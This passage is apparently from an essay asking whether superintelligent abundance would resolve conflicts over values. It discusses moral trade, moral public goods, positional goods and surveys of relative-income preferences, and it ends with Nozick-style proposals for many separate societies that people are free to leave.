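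He buys comforts first, because the first dollars he spends on them do him the most good. Once he has spent $400, another dollar of comfort adds less than the 0.025 he gets from a dollar spent on the project, so he spends the rest on the project. With $300 he spends nothing on the project and might not even know he wants it. With $10,000 he spends 96% of his money on it, and with $100 trillion he spends nearly all of it.

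A limitless project looks like good news if its aim is other people's welfare, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see no guarantee that the wants that are slowest to fill will be altruistic. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to his own image. This is a problem for the hopeful argument that most of us, though only slightly altruistic, will soon satisfy our selfish wants and have the rest of our money left for good causes. Forethought's model also gives its person a slight concern for something that everybody values, worth a five-billionth as much to him per dollar as his own project. However rich he becomes, he never spends anything on it when acting alone, because his own project is always the better buy. Slight concern is enough for the planner with her $100 law, but not for someone who also has a selfish want that never fills up.

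Few people today have values on a cosmic scale, but Forethought gives two theoretical reasons why moral values in particular might be linear. First, if the good of creating a happy life here doesn't depend on how many happy lives exist in distant galaxies or existed long ago, then, under some standard technical assumptions, value must rise in proportion to the number of lives. Second, even if extra goodness becomes less valuable as the total grows, one person can affect only a tiny part of the total, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Forethought also expects people with linear values to accept gambles that others refuse, such as giving up safe resources nearby for distant ones that aliens may already occupy, and to end up owning most resources. These are reasons to take linear values seriously, but they aren't evidence that ordinary people will adopt them.

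The best available evidence on how great wealth affects people's priorities is the behaviour of billionaires. MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay puts their combined wealth at about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, this would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. The same gifts would be 5% of income under Forbes's later estimate of $20.1 trillion (2026), and nearly 7% under the research firm Altrata's estimate of $15.1 trillion, reported by Fortune (2026).

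This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that wealth will make people generous, since billionaires should have satisfied their ordinary wants long ago. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that within rich countries, richer people may give away a smaller share of their money. But 6% is far more than epsilon. If the owners of a vastly larger economy gave at that rate and chose the right causes, they could pay for the $40,000 basic income. A single year's gifts may also understate what billionaires intend to give, because they leave out money planned for foundations after death. The average is less reassuring if very few people end up with power, since some billionaires give almost nothing, and one of them might be in charge.

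### Trade between people with different values

Two people with different moral views can sometimes both get more of what they want by making a deal, which Ord calls moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, who is a vegetarian because animals suffer, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat because it's convenient. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause that matters more to the other, and both think the world is better for it.

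Trade can work even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. A colleague points out that the gifts will cancel out, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both of them like. The deal can still make sense if both are somewhat overconfident about their own side. If each thinks their side spends money twice as effectively as the other, each sees the two campaign gifts as a net $500 for their side. Oxfam is still the better choice if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

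Nobody has to become richer for this trade to happen, and the main obstacles are trust and incentives rather than a shortage of money. Victoria has to trust that Paul is avoiding meat and that he wasn't about to give it up anyway. Ord thinks contract law can't help with the second problem, because it's hard even for Paul to know what he would otherwise have done. People might also take up bad habits in the hope of being paid to stop. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make contracts ironclad and negotiations cheap, which would help with broken promises. An AI that could predict Paul's behaviour might also help establish what he would have done without the deal, though that is my extrapolation from their argument.

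Abundance makes one kind of moral trade much more rewarding, because it leaves people with huge resources that they hardly care about. Suppose there are a million galaxies in reach, and two groups each own half of every one. One group wants a good society by ordinary human standards and would be content with the Milky Way. The other wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where they are. If the first group trades its share of all the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it gets nearly everything it wants, and the second goes from 50% of its ideal to 99.9999%. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who use this example, think such a deal might be possible even if one group were much smaller. But it requires that neither group objects to what the other does with its galaxies, and that neither expects to gain more by threatening the other than by trading.

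Now suppose both groups have linear values. One wants as much pleasure as possible and the other as much freedom, and a galaxy designed for one is worthless to the other. Changing how they divide the galaxies helps one group only by hurting the other. They can still trade if they differ in some further way, for instance if one is more patient, more willing to take risks or more interested in nearby stars. Otherwise they need a hybrid good, which serves both values, such as a society whose members are both free and blissful. Suppose a hybrid galaxy is 70% as good by each group's standard as one designed for that group alone. Building hybrids everywhere then gives each group 70% of what it would get from having every galaxy to itself, compared with 50% from an equal split. If a hybrid is only 40% as good, both groups do better with the equal split.

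Even a perfect hybrid can only double what each of two groups gets. With a hundred groups holding equal shares, each could in theory gain a hundredfold, but one design would have to be almost ideal by a hundred standards, and Forethought doubts that such a design usually exists. Similar values can make compromise harder. Two people who both prize worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship will honour both gods.

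Where trade can't help, the outcome depends mostly on how much each group owned to begin with. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of this kind, altruists would still make up only one in a hundred of those competing for the galaxies. Abundance leaves the conflict over whose values should prevail almost unchanged among these competitors.

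### What everyone values a little

This problem may be solvable if people with different private aims also share a weaker one. As Forethought recounts, the economist Milton Friedman noticed the underlying idea in 1962. He was distressed by poverty and would benefit from its relief whoever paid for it, so he thought people might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did". The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody will pay for alone.

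In *Moral public goods*, Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. With logarithmic utility, a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving a coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. But if a tax makes every noble give a coin, he loses one coin and the peasants gain a thousand, which he values at ten times his loss. He will therefore vote for the tax even though he would never donate on his own. On these assumptions, he would support raising the tax until it took 45% of the nobles' income and made the peasants' income five and a half times as large.

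Forethought applies the same reasoning to a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can use the galaxy for a private project worth 1,000 points to the owner and nothing to anyone else, or for a shared good worth 1 point to everyone. Acting separately, they all choose their private projects and get 1,000 points each. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million points from the same number of galaxies, so the whole gain comes from agreement.

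Unfortunately, each owner would do better still by letting the others pay. The table shows one owner's points.

| | The others fund private projects | The others fund the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| He funds his private project | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| He funds the shared good | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Whatever the others do, he gains 999 points by keeping his galaxy for himself. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up back at 1,000.

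A contract that takes effect only if enough people sign could fund a shared good, but people may still not sign. If it requires everyone, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires 90%, each person will hope that the others reach the threshold without him. Forethought modelled a population of 100 million in which each signatory pays $1. When people valued a dollar of the shared good at 0.1% of a dollar for themselves, the contract succeeded 99% of the time. When they valued it at 0.001%, the contract succeeded only 0.001% of the time, although success would have given each person a benefit worth $900. With advanced technology, a person who expects such a contract might also avoid paying by altering his own mind so that he no longer cares about the shared good, since nobody would then have a reason to ask him to pay.

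Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods. This would work, but it gives up the Pareto improvement that helped make abundance attractive, because a person who cares nothing for the shared goods pays the tax and gets nothing back. Voters must also choose which goods to fund, and they need an aggregation rule to do so.

The number of people matters as well. Forethought's model with the $400 of comforts shows this for a world with $100 trillion to spend.

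| | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With coordination, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, so giving becomes a better use of his money than his own project. With fewer than five billion owners, the shared good would still get nothing. Forethought thinks people may value their private aims thousands, millions or perhaps even billions of times as much as the shared one, so it favours spreading power widely.

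That advice can backfire if selfish wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose there are 1,000 units of wealth, and each person wants exactly one unit for himself and values a unit of the shared good a thousandth as much. A single owner would keep one unit and put 999 into the shared good. If 500 people owned two units each, each would keep one and contribute the other, so the shared good would get only 500. Even if they could all agree to give up the units they kept, the extra 500 units of shared good would be worth only half as much to each person as the unit he gave up.

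People may also prefer to share with a smaller group. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a benefit to his nation a hundred times as much as one to all humanity. If a billion of the world's ten billion people are fellow nationalists, he gets ten times as much from a pact with them as from a pact with everyone. Large blocs might then each fund a good of their own, and the conflict would be between blocs instead of individuals.

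A more basic doubt is whether people want these shared goods at all. In a comment on *Moral public goods*, one reader argued that if people valued a world without extreme poverty, they would do more together to end it, and concluded that donors mainly want to be seen as good, if only by themselves. This is probably too cynical, since governments do tax people to feed the hungry. But the way people give should still worry Forethought, which acknowledges that people rarely give much more after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes, whatever it could buy. If rich people keep doing this, an agreement that made every contribution a million times more effective would not raise the billionaires' 6% at all.

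## Does abundance end competition for rank and for things that cannot be copied?

Growth can't help Ben own more land than Ana and Chloe if their holdings grow as fast as his. It also can't produce a second original of the *Mona Lisa* or let two people each be the sole ruler of the same country.

The economist Fred Hirsch built a theory around such wants in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He distinguished the material economy, whose output can keep growing without loss of quality as technology improves, from the positional economy, which consists of goods, jobs and social relationships that stay scarce even as productivity rises. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

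He took part of this from Roy Harrod, a British economist who asked in 1958 whether growth could ever leave everybody satisfied. Harrod called things that everyone could eventually have "democratic wealth" and things that only a minority could ever have "oligarchic wealth". His examples of oligarchic wealth were a home in the most desirable part of New York, fine old paintings, and a mansion with a large staff.

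Hirsch never clearly defined a positional good, and later writers have used the term in several ways. In *What is a positional good?*, Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as a scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without lowering its quality, at least in the short or medium term. It is "positional" because who gets it depends on people's rank in something else, usually wealth. If ten families want the only two houses on a beach, the two that can pay most will get them. If all ten become a thousand times richer, the same two will still get the houses, at perhaps a thousand times the price.

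The economist Robert Frank uses "positional" for goods that people value largely by comparison with others of the same kind. A beach house is positional in Hirsch's sense even if its owner only wants to swim and doesn't compare it with other houses. Headphones can be positional in Frank's sense even if nobody else ever sees them, because they sound worse once you have tried a better pair. Abundance could not give everyone a house on the beach. It could give everyone the better headphones, though the next model might make those disappointing too.

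Most philosophers follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who use the term "positional goods" for goods whose value to you depends on how much of them you have compared with other people. Education is their main example, and they argue that taking some away from the best educated makes everyone else better off in at least one respect. Tyssedal thinks this is a mistake. Suppose ten people want three attractive jobs, and the three with the most education get them. If the government cut everyone's schooling to the level of the least educated, there would still be three jobs, and employers would find some other way to choose. An AI tutor that gave all ten a superb education wouldn't create a fourth job either. The fixed number of jobs matters most in this example, and it would cause competition even among people with no interest in status.

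### Which shortages could technology relieve?

Hirsch described several reasons why supply can be fixed, and technology would help with some much more than others. Landscapes and Old Master paintings are physically scarce, since nobody can make more of them. Roads, suburbs and quiet holiday villages have what he called incidental social scarcity, because people want them for their own sake but each extra user makes them less pleasant for the rest. Status symbols have direct social scarcity, because people enjoy them for being rare.

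Technology could probably relieve a lot of crowding. Tunnels and better vehicles would reduce traffic, and a civilization that could build in space might have room for millions of new villages. Crowding at the top of organizations would be harder to relieve. Hirsch thought people enjoy leadership less when they have to share it, and the number of presidents depends on the number of countries, however rich they are.

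Tyssedal points out that a fixed supply of a physically scarce good matters little if people will accept a substitute whose supply isn't fixed. A perfect copy of a Vermeer would satisfy someone who wants to look at it, but not a collector who wants the canvas that Vermeer touched. Similarly, a pilgrim who believes only one hill is holy won't accept another. Robots could staff Harrod's mansion, which would turn it into democratic wealth unless the owner insists on human servants, as some people surely would. The economist Alex Imas, in *What Will Be Scarce?*, expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value because a human being made or provided them.

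Technology can't relieve direct social scarcity at all, since making more of a status symbol destroys what people wanted from it.

### Running to stay in place

Competition for a fixed good can also use up resources without producing any more of the good. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," Hirsch wrote (quoted in Xiao 2024). Suppose each of the ten job-seekers studies for an extra year to get ahead. If their ranking stays the same, the same three people get the jobs, but the group has spent ten more years studying. Each of the three winners had a good reason to study, because he might have lost his place without the extra year. All ten would have been better off if they had agreed not to do it.

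Auctioning the beach house also leads to waste, because people give up evenings and holidays to earn enough to outbid each other. This waste is easy to miss because the buyer's money goes to the seller, who can spend it. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes such "expenditure arms races", which arise because people care about their relative position more in some areas than in others. If people compare houses but not free time, each will work longer to buy a bigger house. Everyone ends up with a bigger house and less free time, but nobody moves up in rank.

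Superintelligence might end this waste. If machines did all the paid work, nobody could get ahead by working late. But people would then have few honest ways to improve their rank, so whoever owned most when the machines took over might have first claim on every beach from then on. That would give people a strong reason to fight over the starting shares. Drexler's single large decision would make greed for positional goods look more sensible, because it would settle everyone's rank permanently.

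Hirsch thought growth pushes people into these contests. Once they have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start competing for suburban homes, superior jobs and status symbols, which growth can't supply to everyone. He feared this would "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", which suggests another reason the post-war bargain over growth didn't last. He somewhat overstated how fierce the competition is by calling it zero-sum. Tyssedal notes that where supply is only nearly fixed, one person can sometimes gain without another losing, as when a suburb has room for a few more houses.

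### Measuring gains against a rival

To add concern for rank to Drexler's two-party example, suppose each party's utility is ln(own resources) − *b* × ln(the rival's resources). The rival's resources don't matter if *b* is 0, as in the original example, and only the ratio of the two parties' resources matters if *b* is 1. As before, A and B start with 0.5 each and the total grows to 1,000.

| *b* | Equal split: gain to each | A takes 90%: gain to A | A takes 90%: gain to B | Smallest share that leaves B no worse off |
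|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 4.85 | 1.55 | 2.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.73 | 3.52 | −0.32 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 50% |

With *b* at 0.5, the argument from abundance is weaker but still works. Both sides gain a lot from an equal split, and even the loser of a 90/10 split comes out ahead. Above 0.71, that loser feels worse off than today despite being two hundred times richer. Even a millionfold increase in wealth would raise that limit only to 0.85. When *b* is 1, growth makes no difference. An equal split leaves both sides feeling no better off than today, and any gain for A is an equal loss for B.

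Concern for rank also makes a fight more likely. If a failed grab leaves both parties where they are today, A should try for 90% when its chance of success is above 92% with *b* at 0. With *b* at 0.5, that threshold falls to 71%. B also becomes more willing to resist. A 45% chance of winning an equal split is enough to make fighting better than giving in, down from 77% with *b* at 0, because B now minds being much poorer than A. B's readiness to fight may deter A, but it is still worrying that both parties are quicker to fight.

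Drexler's partial answer, in AI Prospects, is that very unequal wealth would become compatible with high living standards for all. The model supports this claim, because if everyone's resources grow by the same factor, everyone gains as long as *b* is below 1, however unequal their resources were at the start.

But this solution preserves the existing order. Suppose A starts with 0.9 and B with 0.1, the total grows a thousandfold, and they divide it equally. A becomes 556 times richer, but if A's *b* is above 0.74, A still counts the change as a loss and would veto it. In that case, requiring everyone's consent protects the lead of whoever is ahead today.

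In *Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, Hopkins and Kornienko model a society where people care about both what they consume and how they rank in conspicuous spending. Raising the incomes of the poorest makes the poorest better off, but it also sharpens the competition for rank. People in the middle can end up worse off even though their own incomes have risen, so growth that favours the poor may not be a Pareto improvement, judged by people's own preferences.

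### How much do people care about relative income?

So a lot depends on *b*. In 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway introduced a simple way to study it. They asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds, one where they had more than others and one where they had less than others but more than in the first world.

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes figures from a survey with this design. Asked to assume the same prices in both worlds, 33% of people would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. When all four amounts were quadrupled, 48% chose the smaller income. In the model above, a person chooses the smaller income if his *b* is more than a third.

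The rise from 33% to 48% is awkward for Drexler because it suggests that rank matters more as incomes rise. If *b* stayed constant, people would answer both questions the same way. Similarly, Dynan and Ravina's *Increasing Income Inequality, External Habits, and Self-Reported Happiness* found that people's happiness depends partly on how well their group is doing compared with the average in their area, and found some evidence that this effect is much stronger for groups with above-average incomes.

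The largest survey of this kind in Germany is more favorable to Drexler. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 adults in December 2022 to choose between €3,000 a month while others got €2,000, and €4,000 while others got €6,000. About 33% chose the smaller income, which implies a *b* above 0.26 in the model. The rest preferred the larger income or had no preference. People with higher household incomes were no more likely to choose relative advantage, and those in the top bracket were if anything less likely to.

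At a *b* of 0.26, the loser of a 90/10 split still gains about 3.3, so most of the German answers are consistent with Drexler's argument. Some of the 33% may have a much higher *b*, but to reach 0.71, a person would have to prefer €3,000 among people on €2,000 to about €6,500 among people on €6,000, even though the second income is more than double the first and still higher than everyone else's. Few people seem likely to make that choice.

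The answers also depend on what people are comparing. In the German survey, 25% chose relative advantage for working hours and 16% for debt. A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people chose relative than absolute advantage. Hanson's *Mea Culpa*, on Overcoming Bias, summarizes four earlier studies that show a similar pattern. In a random sample of Swedes, people cared a great deal about relative income and relative cars, but much less about relative leisure or car safety. Solnick and Hemenway found the strongest concern for relative position in attractiveness and intelligence, and some of the weakest in holidays, health and safety. However, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found considerable concern for relative position even in holidays and insurance. Still, people seem to value an extra decade of healthy life nearly as much when their neighbours get one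 too, and a superintelligence might well be able to provide it.

Imaginary choices are weak evidence. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* reports that the answers depend on how the survey is built and on what respondents know, and argues that people's real choices show more interest in real income than in relative income. Behringer and his colleagues did check whether their questions measure what they are supposed to, and found that people who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the smaller income, even after allowing for their satisfaction with their income and their attitudes to work. But immigration, suggested in a comment on Hanson's post, is a good test. Many people leave a respectable position in a poor country for a humble one in a rich country. Some of them may still be comparing themselves with the neighbours they left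 behind, but their choice is hard to reconcile with a *b* close to 1.

All these people compared themselves with an average. A government that compares itself with a single rival may have a much higher *b*, because its relative strength could decide whether it survives.

### Wanting what others can't have

Some people want others to go without. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that people enjoy owning a thing more when someone who can't have it wants it more than they do. In their model, a thing's value to its owner is how much he likes it plus a bonus that depends on how much more an excluded person would have liked it. Unlike ordinary showing off, this doesn't require the owner to show the thing to anyone.

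Their first experiment involved 118 people and a custom-made T-shirt. Participants bid for a shirt and could buy one if a randomly drawn price was lower than their bid. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from bidding. The die roll had nothing to do with the shirts' quality, and there were enough shirts for everybody, yet the median bid was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

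An online experiment with 446 people separated the pleasure of excluding others from other reasons for offering more, such as feeling lucky to be chosen. Each person named a price for an art print while knowing that one, two or all three of the other people in the group might be barred from buying it. Those who learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did offered $3.67 on average when one person might be barred, and 68 cents more when all three might be. Of these participants, 51% raised their offer as more people faced exclusion, 29% left it unchanged and 20% lowered it. Exclusion had no significant effect on the average offer among people who learned that the others wanted the print no more than they did, so its appeal seems to depend on somebody being disappointed.

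Abundance would take this pleasure away, because nobody would be disappointed if a machine could make a print for everyone who wanted one. Sellers would therefore have a reason to limit the supply even of things that cost almost nothing to make. In another of the experiments, 100 people named one price for the print if all of them could buy it, and another if a computer would choose only 60 who could. The median price was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. A seller who paid at least $2 to supply each print would have made more profit by turning away 40% of the customers. Luxury brands already destroy undamaged stock to protect their exclusivity.

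The experiments establish that this wish is common, but they provide little evidence of how strong it is when the stakes are high. Someone who pays an extra dollar or two for a print that a stranger can't have would not necessarily refuse a cure for cancer because the stranger would get it too.

### Neighbours, billionaires and other ladders

People may mostly envy those near them and hardly notice the very rich. Dynan and Ravina's finding concerns people in the same area, and most of us do seem to mind a colleague's pay rise more than a stranger's yacht. If so, Drexler's billionaires could build their starships without upsetting many people. Rivalry between colleagues could remain, though, because a colleague who also becomes a thousand times richer may still gain a little more than you.

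Distant fortunes can also cause resentment. A writer for the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) observes that Elon Musk's rank can change sharply while everyone else's circumstances stay much the same. He argues that people are outraged by Musk's gains and silent about his losses because they read his wealth as "a status score". This probably explains some of the outrage, but some may be about what Musk can do with the money. People who fear a billionaire's influence over elections are objecting to his power, and would still object if they didn't care about rank.

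A better reply is that people can be ranked in many ways. The critics' point that only ten per cent of people can be in the top ten per cent is true of any one list. But Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, reports the writer Will Wilkinson's claim that the number of lists has no limit, so people can avoid fighting over places on any of them. For example, if a thousand people are ranked on a hundred unrelated scales, about 630 of them will be in the top 1% on at least one.

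In *The Economics of Status*, David Friedman recalls a university where students judged status by their own interests. Those who loved drama thought they were the most important people there and that everyone else existed to be their audience. Those who loved politics thought the same of themselves, and believed their friends were there to be herded into meetings. Friedman calls this "everyone at the top of his own ladder", but admits that he is exaggerating and that some students no doubt felt they were at the bottom.

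In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), the economist Vlad Tarko predicts that markets will tend to break up the most harmful status contests into competing hierarchies, and to turn the most damaging ones into more useful competitions for prestige. He thinks governments often prop up a single hierarchy instead. The prediction is encouraging, but it comes from a model, and some contests, such as the one for a country's presidency, don't break up easily because only one person can hold the position.

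Separate ladders can also shift competitive pressure from one group to another. Sanesi (2026) models a society where the poor and the middle class compete in one place, and the middle class and the rich in another. When competition with the poor intensifies, the middle class must spend more to stay ahead of them and has less left for competing with the rich. The rich benefit because they can then spend less to stay ahead of the middle class.

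The ladders in Sanesi's model all measure the same thing, whereas Friedman's students admired different things and could ignore each other, partly because they spent much of their time with people who shared their tastes. A man whose friends, parents and neighbours all judge him by his money can't escape their judgment just by deciding he would rather be good at chess, because he also needs to find people who care about chess.

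## Could every group live in a society of its own?

Friedman's students could ignore each other's ladders because they mostly spent time with people who shared their tastes. People who disagree about ends might do the same on a larger scale. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each get a valley, Ana can leave hers wild, Ben can build his town and Chloe can found her monastery, and nobody has to rank the three plans. Poor societies can rarely afford this, because every group that leaves needs its own houses, schools and hospitals. A world a thousand times richer could easily pay for them.

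### Worlds that people may leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, developed the idea through a thought experiment. You can imagine any world and live in it, but everyone in it can leave for a world they imagine, and the people in that world can do the same. Suppose you make yourself an absolute monarch and exploit your subjects. They would all prefer the same world without you, so they would leave and you would have no subjects. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nozick used the term "east-berlin" for a world that some of its inhabitants are not allowed to leave.

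Being free to leave also gives people bargaining power. If having you as a member is worth 10 to a community that offers you only 4, another community that values you equally can offer 5, a third can offer 6, and so on. Nozick concluded that people in a stable world receive what they contribute to it, unless they all agree to share in some other way.

In the real world, this becomes what Nozick called a "framework for utopias". People may form any community they like and leave it when they wish, but no community may impose its way of life on another. A minimal state stops communities from invading each other, settles their disputes and protects the right to leave. The communities don't have to be liberal. A commune can insist on equal sharing, and a religious village can restrict what its members read. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) gives the example of the Amish,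 who live without electricity. As long as nobody is held captive, outsiders' belief that the Amish would be better off with it is no reason to interfere.

Nozick thought that most utopians could support this arrangement, including missionaries who hope to persuade everyone to join them. Only those who would force others to join have to oppose it.

Superintelligence might weaken the bargaining power that protects people in Nozick's model. The monarch in his model needs subjects, but a ruler whose machines do all the work loses little when people leave, and other communities have little reason to compete for them. But taking them in would also cost almost nothing, so communities might accept them out of kindness, which could protect people as competition did before. People may also still want each other's company, which Nozick counted as a major benefit of living in a community.

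### Islands and private universes

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed a similar scheme in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He began by observing that individual freedom isn't enough for some people, who can live as they want only if those around them follow the same rules. His right to refuse doughnuts, for example, didn't help him when he was on a diet and colleagues kept leaving open boxes of them in the doctors' lounge.

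Alexander therefore imagined a wizard who reveals an empty archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social-justice activists, free-market purists and dieters each settle an island and write their own charter. A united government, UniGov, has an army to stop invasions and pollution that harms other islands. It also prevents communities from broadcasting to neighbours who don't want to hear from them. Anyone who wants to leave an island gets a free ticket, and UniGov will burn down a city that tries to keep them from leaving.

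In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) reduced each society to one person. He divided the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three tasks: finding out what each person values, combining those values in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. Citing Arrow among others, he argued that it is probably impossible to combine people's values without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposed skipping the second task. Assuming that an AI could learn what each person values, it would run a separate simulated universe for each and continually adjust it to suit them. Ana's universe would contain a wilderness and Ben's a town, so no procedure would have to merge their rankings. Someone could even rule as a tyrant, because his subjects could be convincing characters with no consciousness.

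Yampolskiy claimed that this would be better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well. The exception should also include some people who want to live with a particular person. Suppose Ana wants to live with her brother, who would rather live elsewhere. She wishes him no harm, but a simulated brother isn't the person she wants to live with, even if she never discovers the difference. Yampolskiy would let people share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with a "divorce" option if it went badly. He admitted that the universe would then suit each of them less well. To share one, Ana and her brother would again have to combine their preferences.

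The universes would also draw on the same physical resources, and Yampolskiy listed their allocation as a concern. He suggested that software copies of a person, taken at different ages, could each have a universe of their own. Suppose Ana makes nine copies of herself while Ben and Chloe make none. If every universe gets an equal share of the computing power, Ana and her copies together get 83% of it. If every original person gets an equal share, each of the ten Anas gets a tenth as much as Ben. Somebody has to choose between these rules, and Ana and Ben are unlikely to agree on one.

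### The revival of 2026

These ideas are popular again among people who think about life after superintelligence. Max Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed their writing in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* and judged that Nozick's framework was arguably the closest thing they had to a consensus.

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) would treat such a framework as a stage on the way to something better. He calls this stage "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future without having decided what that future is. He compares aiming for it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a direction. A viatopia would probably be rich, peaceful and safe from catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments win. He mentions Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago as possible versions.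 In his earlier version, people's free choices would lead the best societies to prevail over time.

MacAskill's formal definition requires a viatopia to have at least half as much expected value as a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. If that outcome is worth 100 and every other outcome is worth nothing, a society with a 50% chance of reaching it would qualify. But Ben and Chloe would give the 100 to different futures, so a society could be a viatopia by Ben's standards and not by Chloe's. In a reply to the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people also disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Whoever sets the rules for debating values will influence the eventual choice between them, though it may well still be wise to postpone that choice until people understand the values better.

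Ramsahoye focuses more on whether a world of many societies would last. He classifies the possible outcomes by how well cultures pass on their values and how easily people and ideas move between them.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures pass on their values well | Enclosure: each society survives, but its members can't leave | Many distinct societies, and people can move between them |
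| Cultures pass on their values badly | Collapse: cultures decay and nothing replaces them | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere |

He hopes for distinct societies with open borders. He doesn't estimate how likely they are, but the table shows a dilemma that Aaron Aggarwal describes in his part of the article. A community can protect itself from takeover by closing its borders and filtering what its members see, but this also traps them. Aggarwal thinks the answer depends on whether defences can be selective. A good filter might block propaganda that an AI has tailored to someone's weaknesses but let through a letter from a cousin who left and is happy, though the community's elders may consider the letter more dangerous.

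Ramsahoye also fears that a world could remain diverse forever without getting any better, whereas Nozick was content to let people stagnate if they wished. Ramsahoye would like some process of reflection to select the "most morally advanced" societies. But that would require a common ranking of ways of life, and people wanted separate societies because they couldn't agree on one.

### Who makes the common rules?

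With separate societies, people no longer have to decide many questions together. Ana, Ben and Chloe, for example, don't have to vote on each other's diets, working hours or prayers. But they still need some common rules, and Nozick, Alexander and Yampolskiy suggest different ones.

| | Nozick | Alexander | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the boundaries? | A minimal state | UniGov and its army | A superintelligence that runs the physical world |
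| What does leaving involve? | A right to leave, with debts and family duties unsettled | A free ticket, and perhaps a tax | "Divorce" from a shared universe |
| What must children learn? | That other communities exist | A compulsory UniGov class | No rule given |
| Where does the space come from? | Justly acquired property | Empty islands | Simulation |

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of such proposals, points out that nobody can be free to leave the authority that protects the right to leave. If Chloe's monastery could withdraw from UniGov, it could then stop its members from leaving. People therefore have to agree on how to choose this authority and limit its power, or live under one they didn't choose. Nozick wrote that he had "nothing special to add" to the standard literature on that problem.

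The authority also has to decide what counts as being free to leave. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports an objection by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that a state protecting exit must decide how easy to make it, and so can never be merely a framework. He also worries that its taxes would destroy communities that produce little surplus. Abundance would solve the tax problem, but it would not settle whether the state owes a departing member only a ticket or also a house, language lessons and protection from angry relatives.

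Suppose a woman rates her village at 50 and another community at 70, but moving would mean losing friends and family she values at 30. She stays, though the village isn't the best place for her. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, concludes that people's decision to stay shows that a community is ideal for them only if they would lose nothing by leaving and nobody is coercing them. A superintelligence could find her a suitable community and pay for the move, but it couldn't give her forty years of shared memories with her new neighbours. Nozick recognised this difficulty. He wrote that "If you don't like it here, don't join" has more force than telling someone to leave, and suggested that people insist on a contract promising compensation if their community changes.

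A right to leave also does little for someone no other community will take. Alexander answers that UniGov's capital admits everyone. He describes the capital as inoffensive and neutral, but like anywhere else it must have laws about drugs, schools and public worship. Its residents will come from all the other islands and will disagree about those laws.

Protecting people's freedom to leave their society may not be enough. Ramsahoye would allow non-violent interventions to dismantle a regime that traps its members. If cultures can't defend themselves against an expansionist neighbour, he thinks other cultures may have to exclude that neighbour or even eliminate it. Communities will want a good deal of say over an authority with such powers, and an expansionist community will probably claim that it is only preaching its beliefs.

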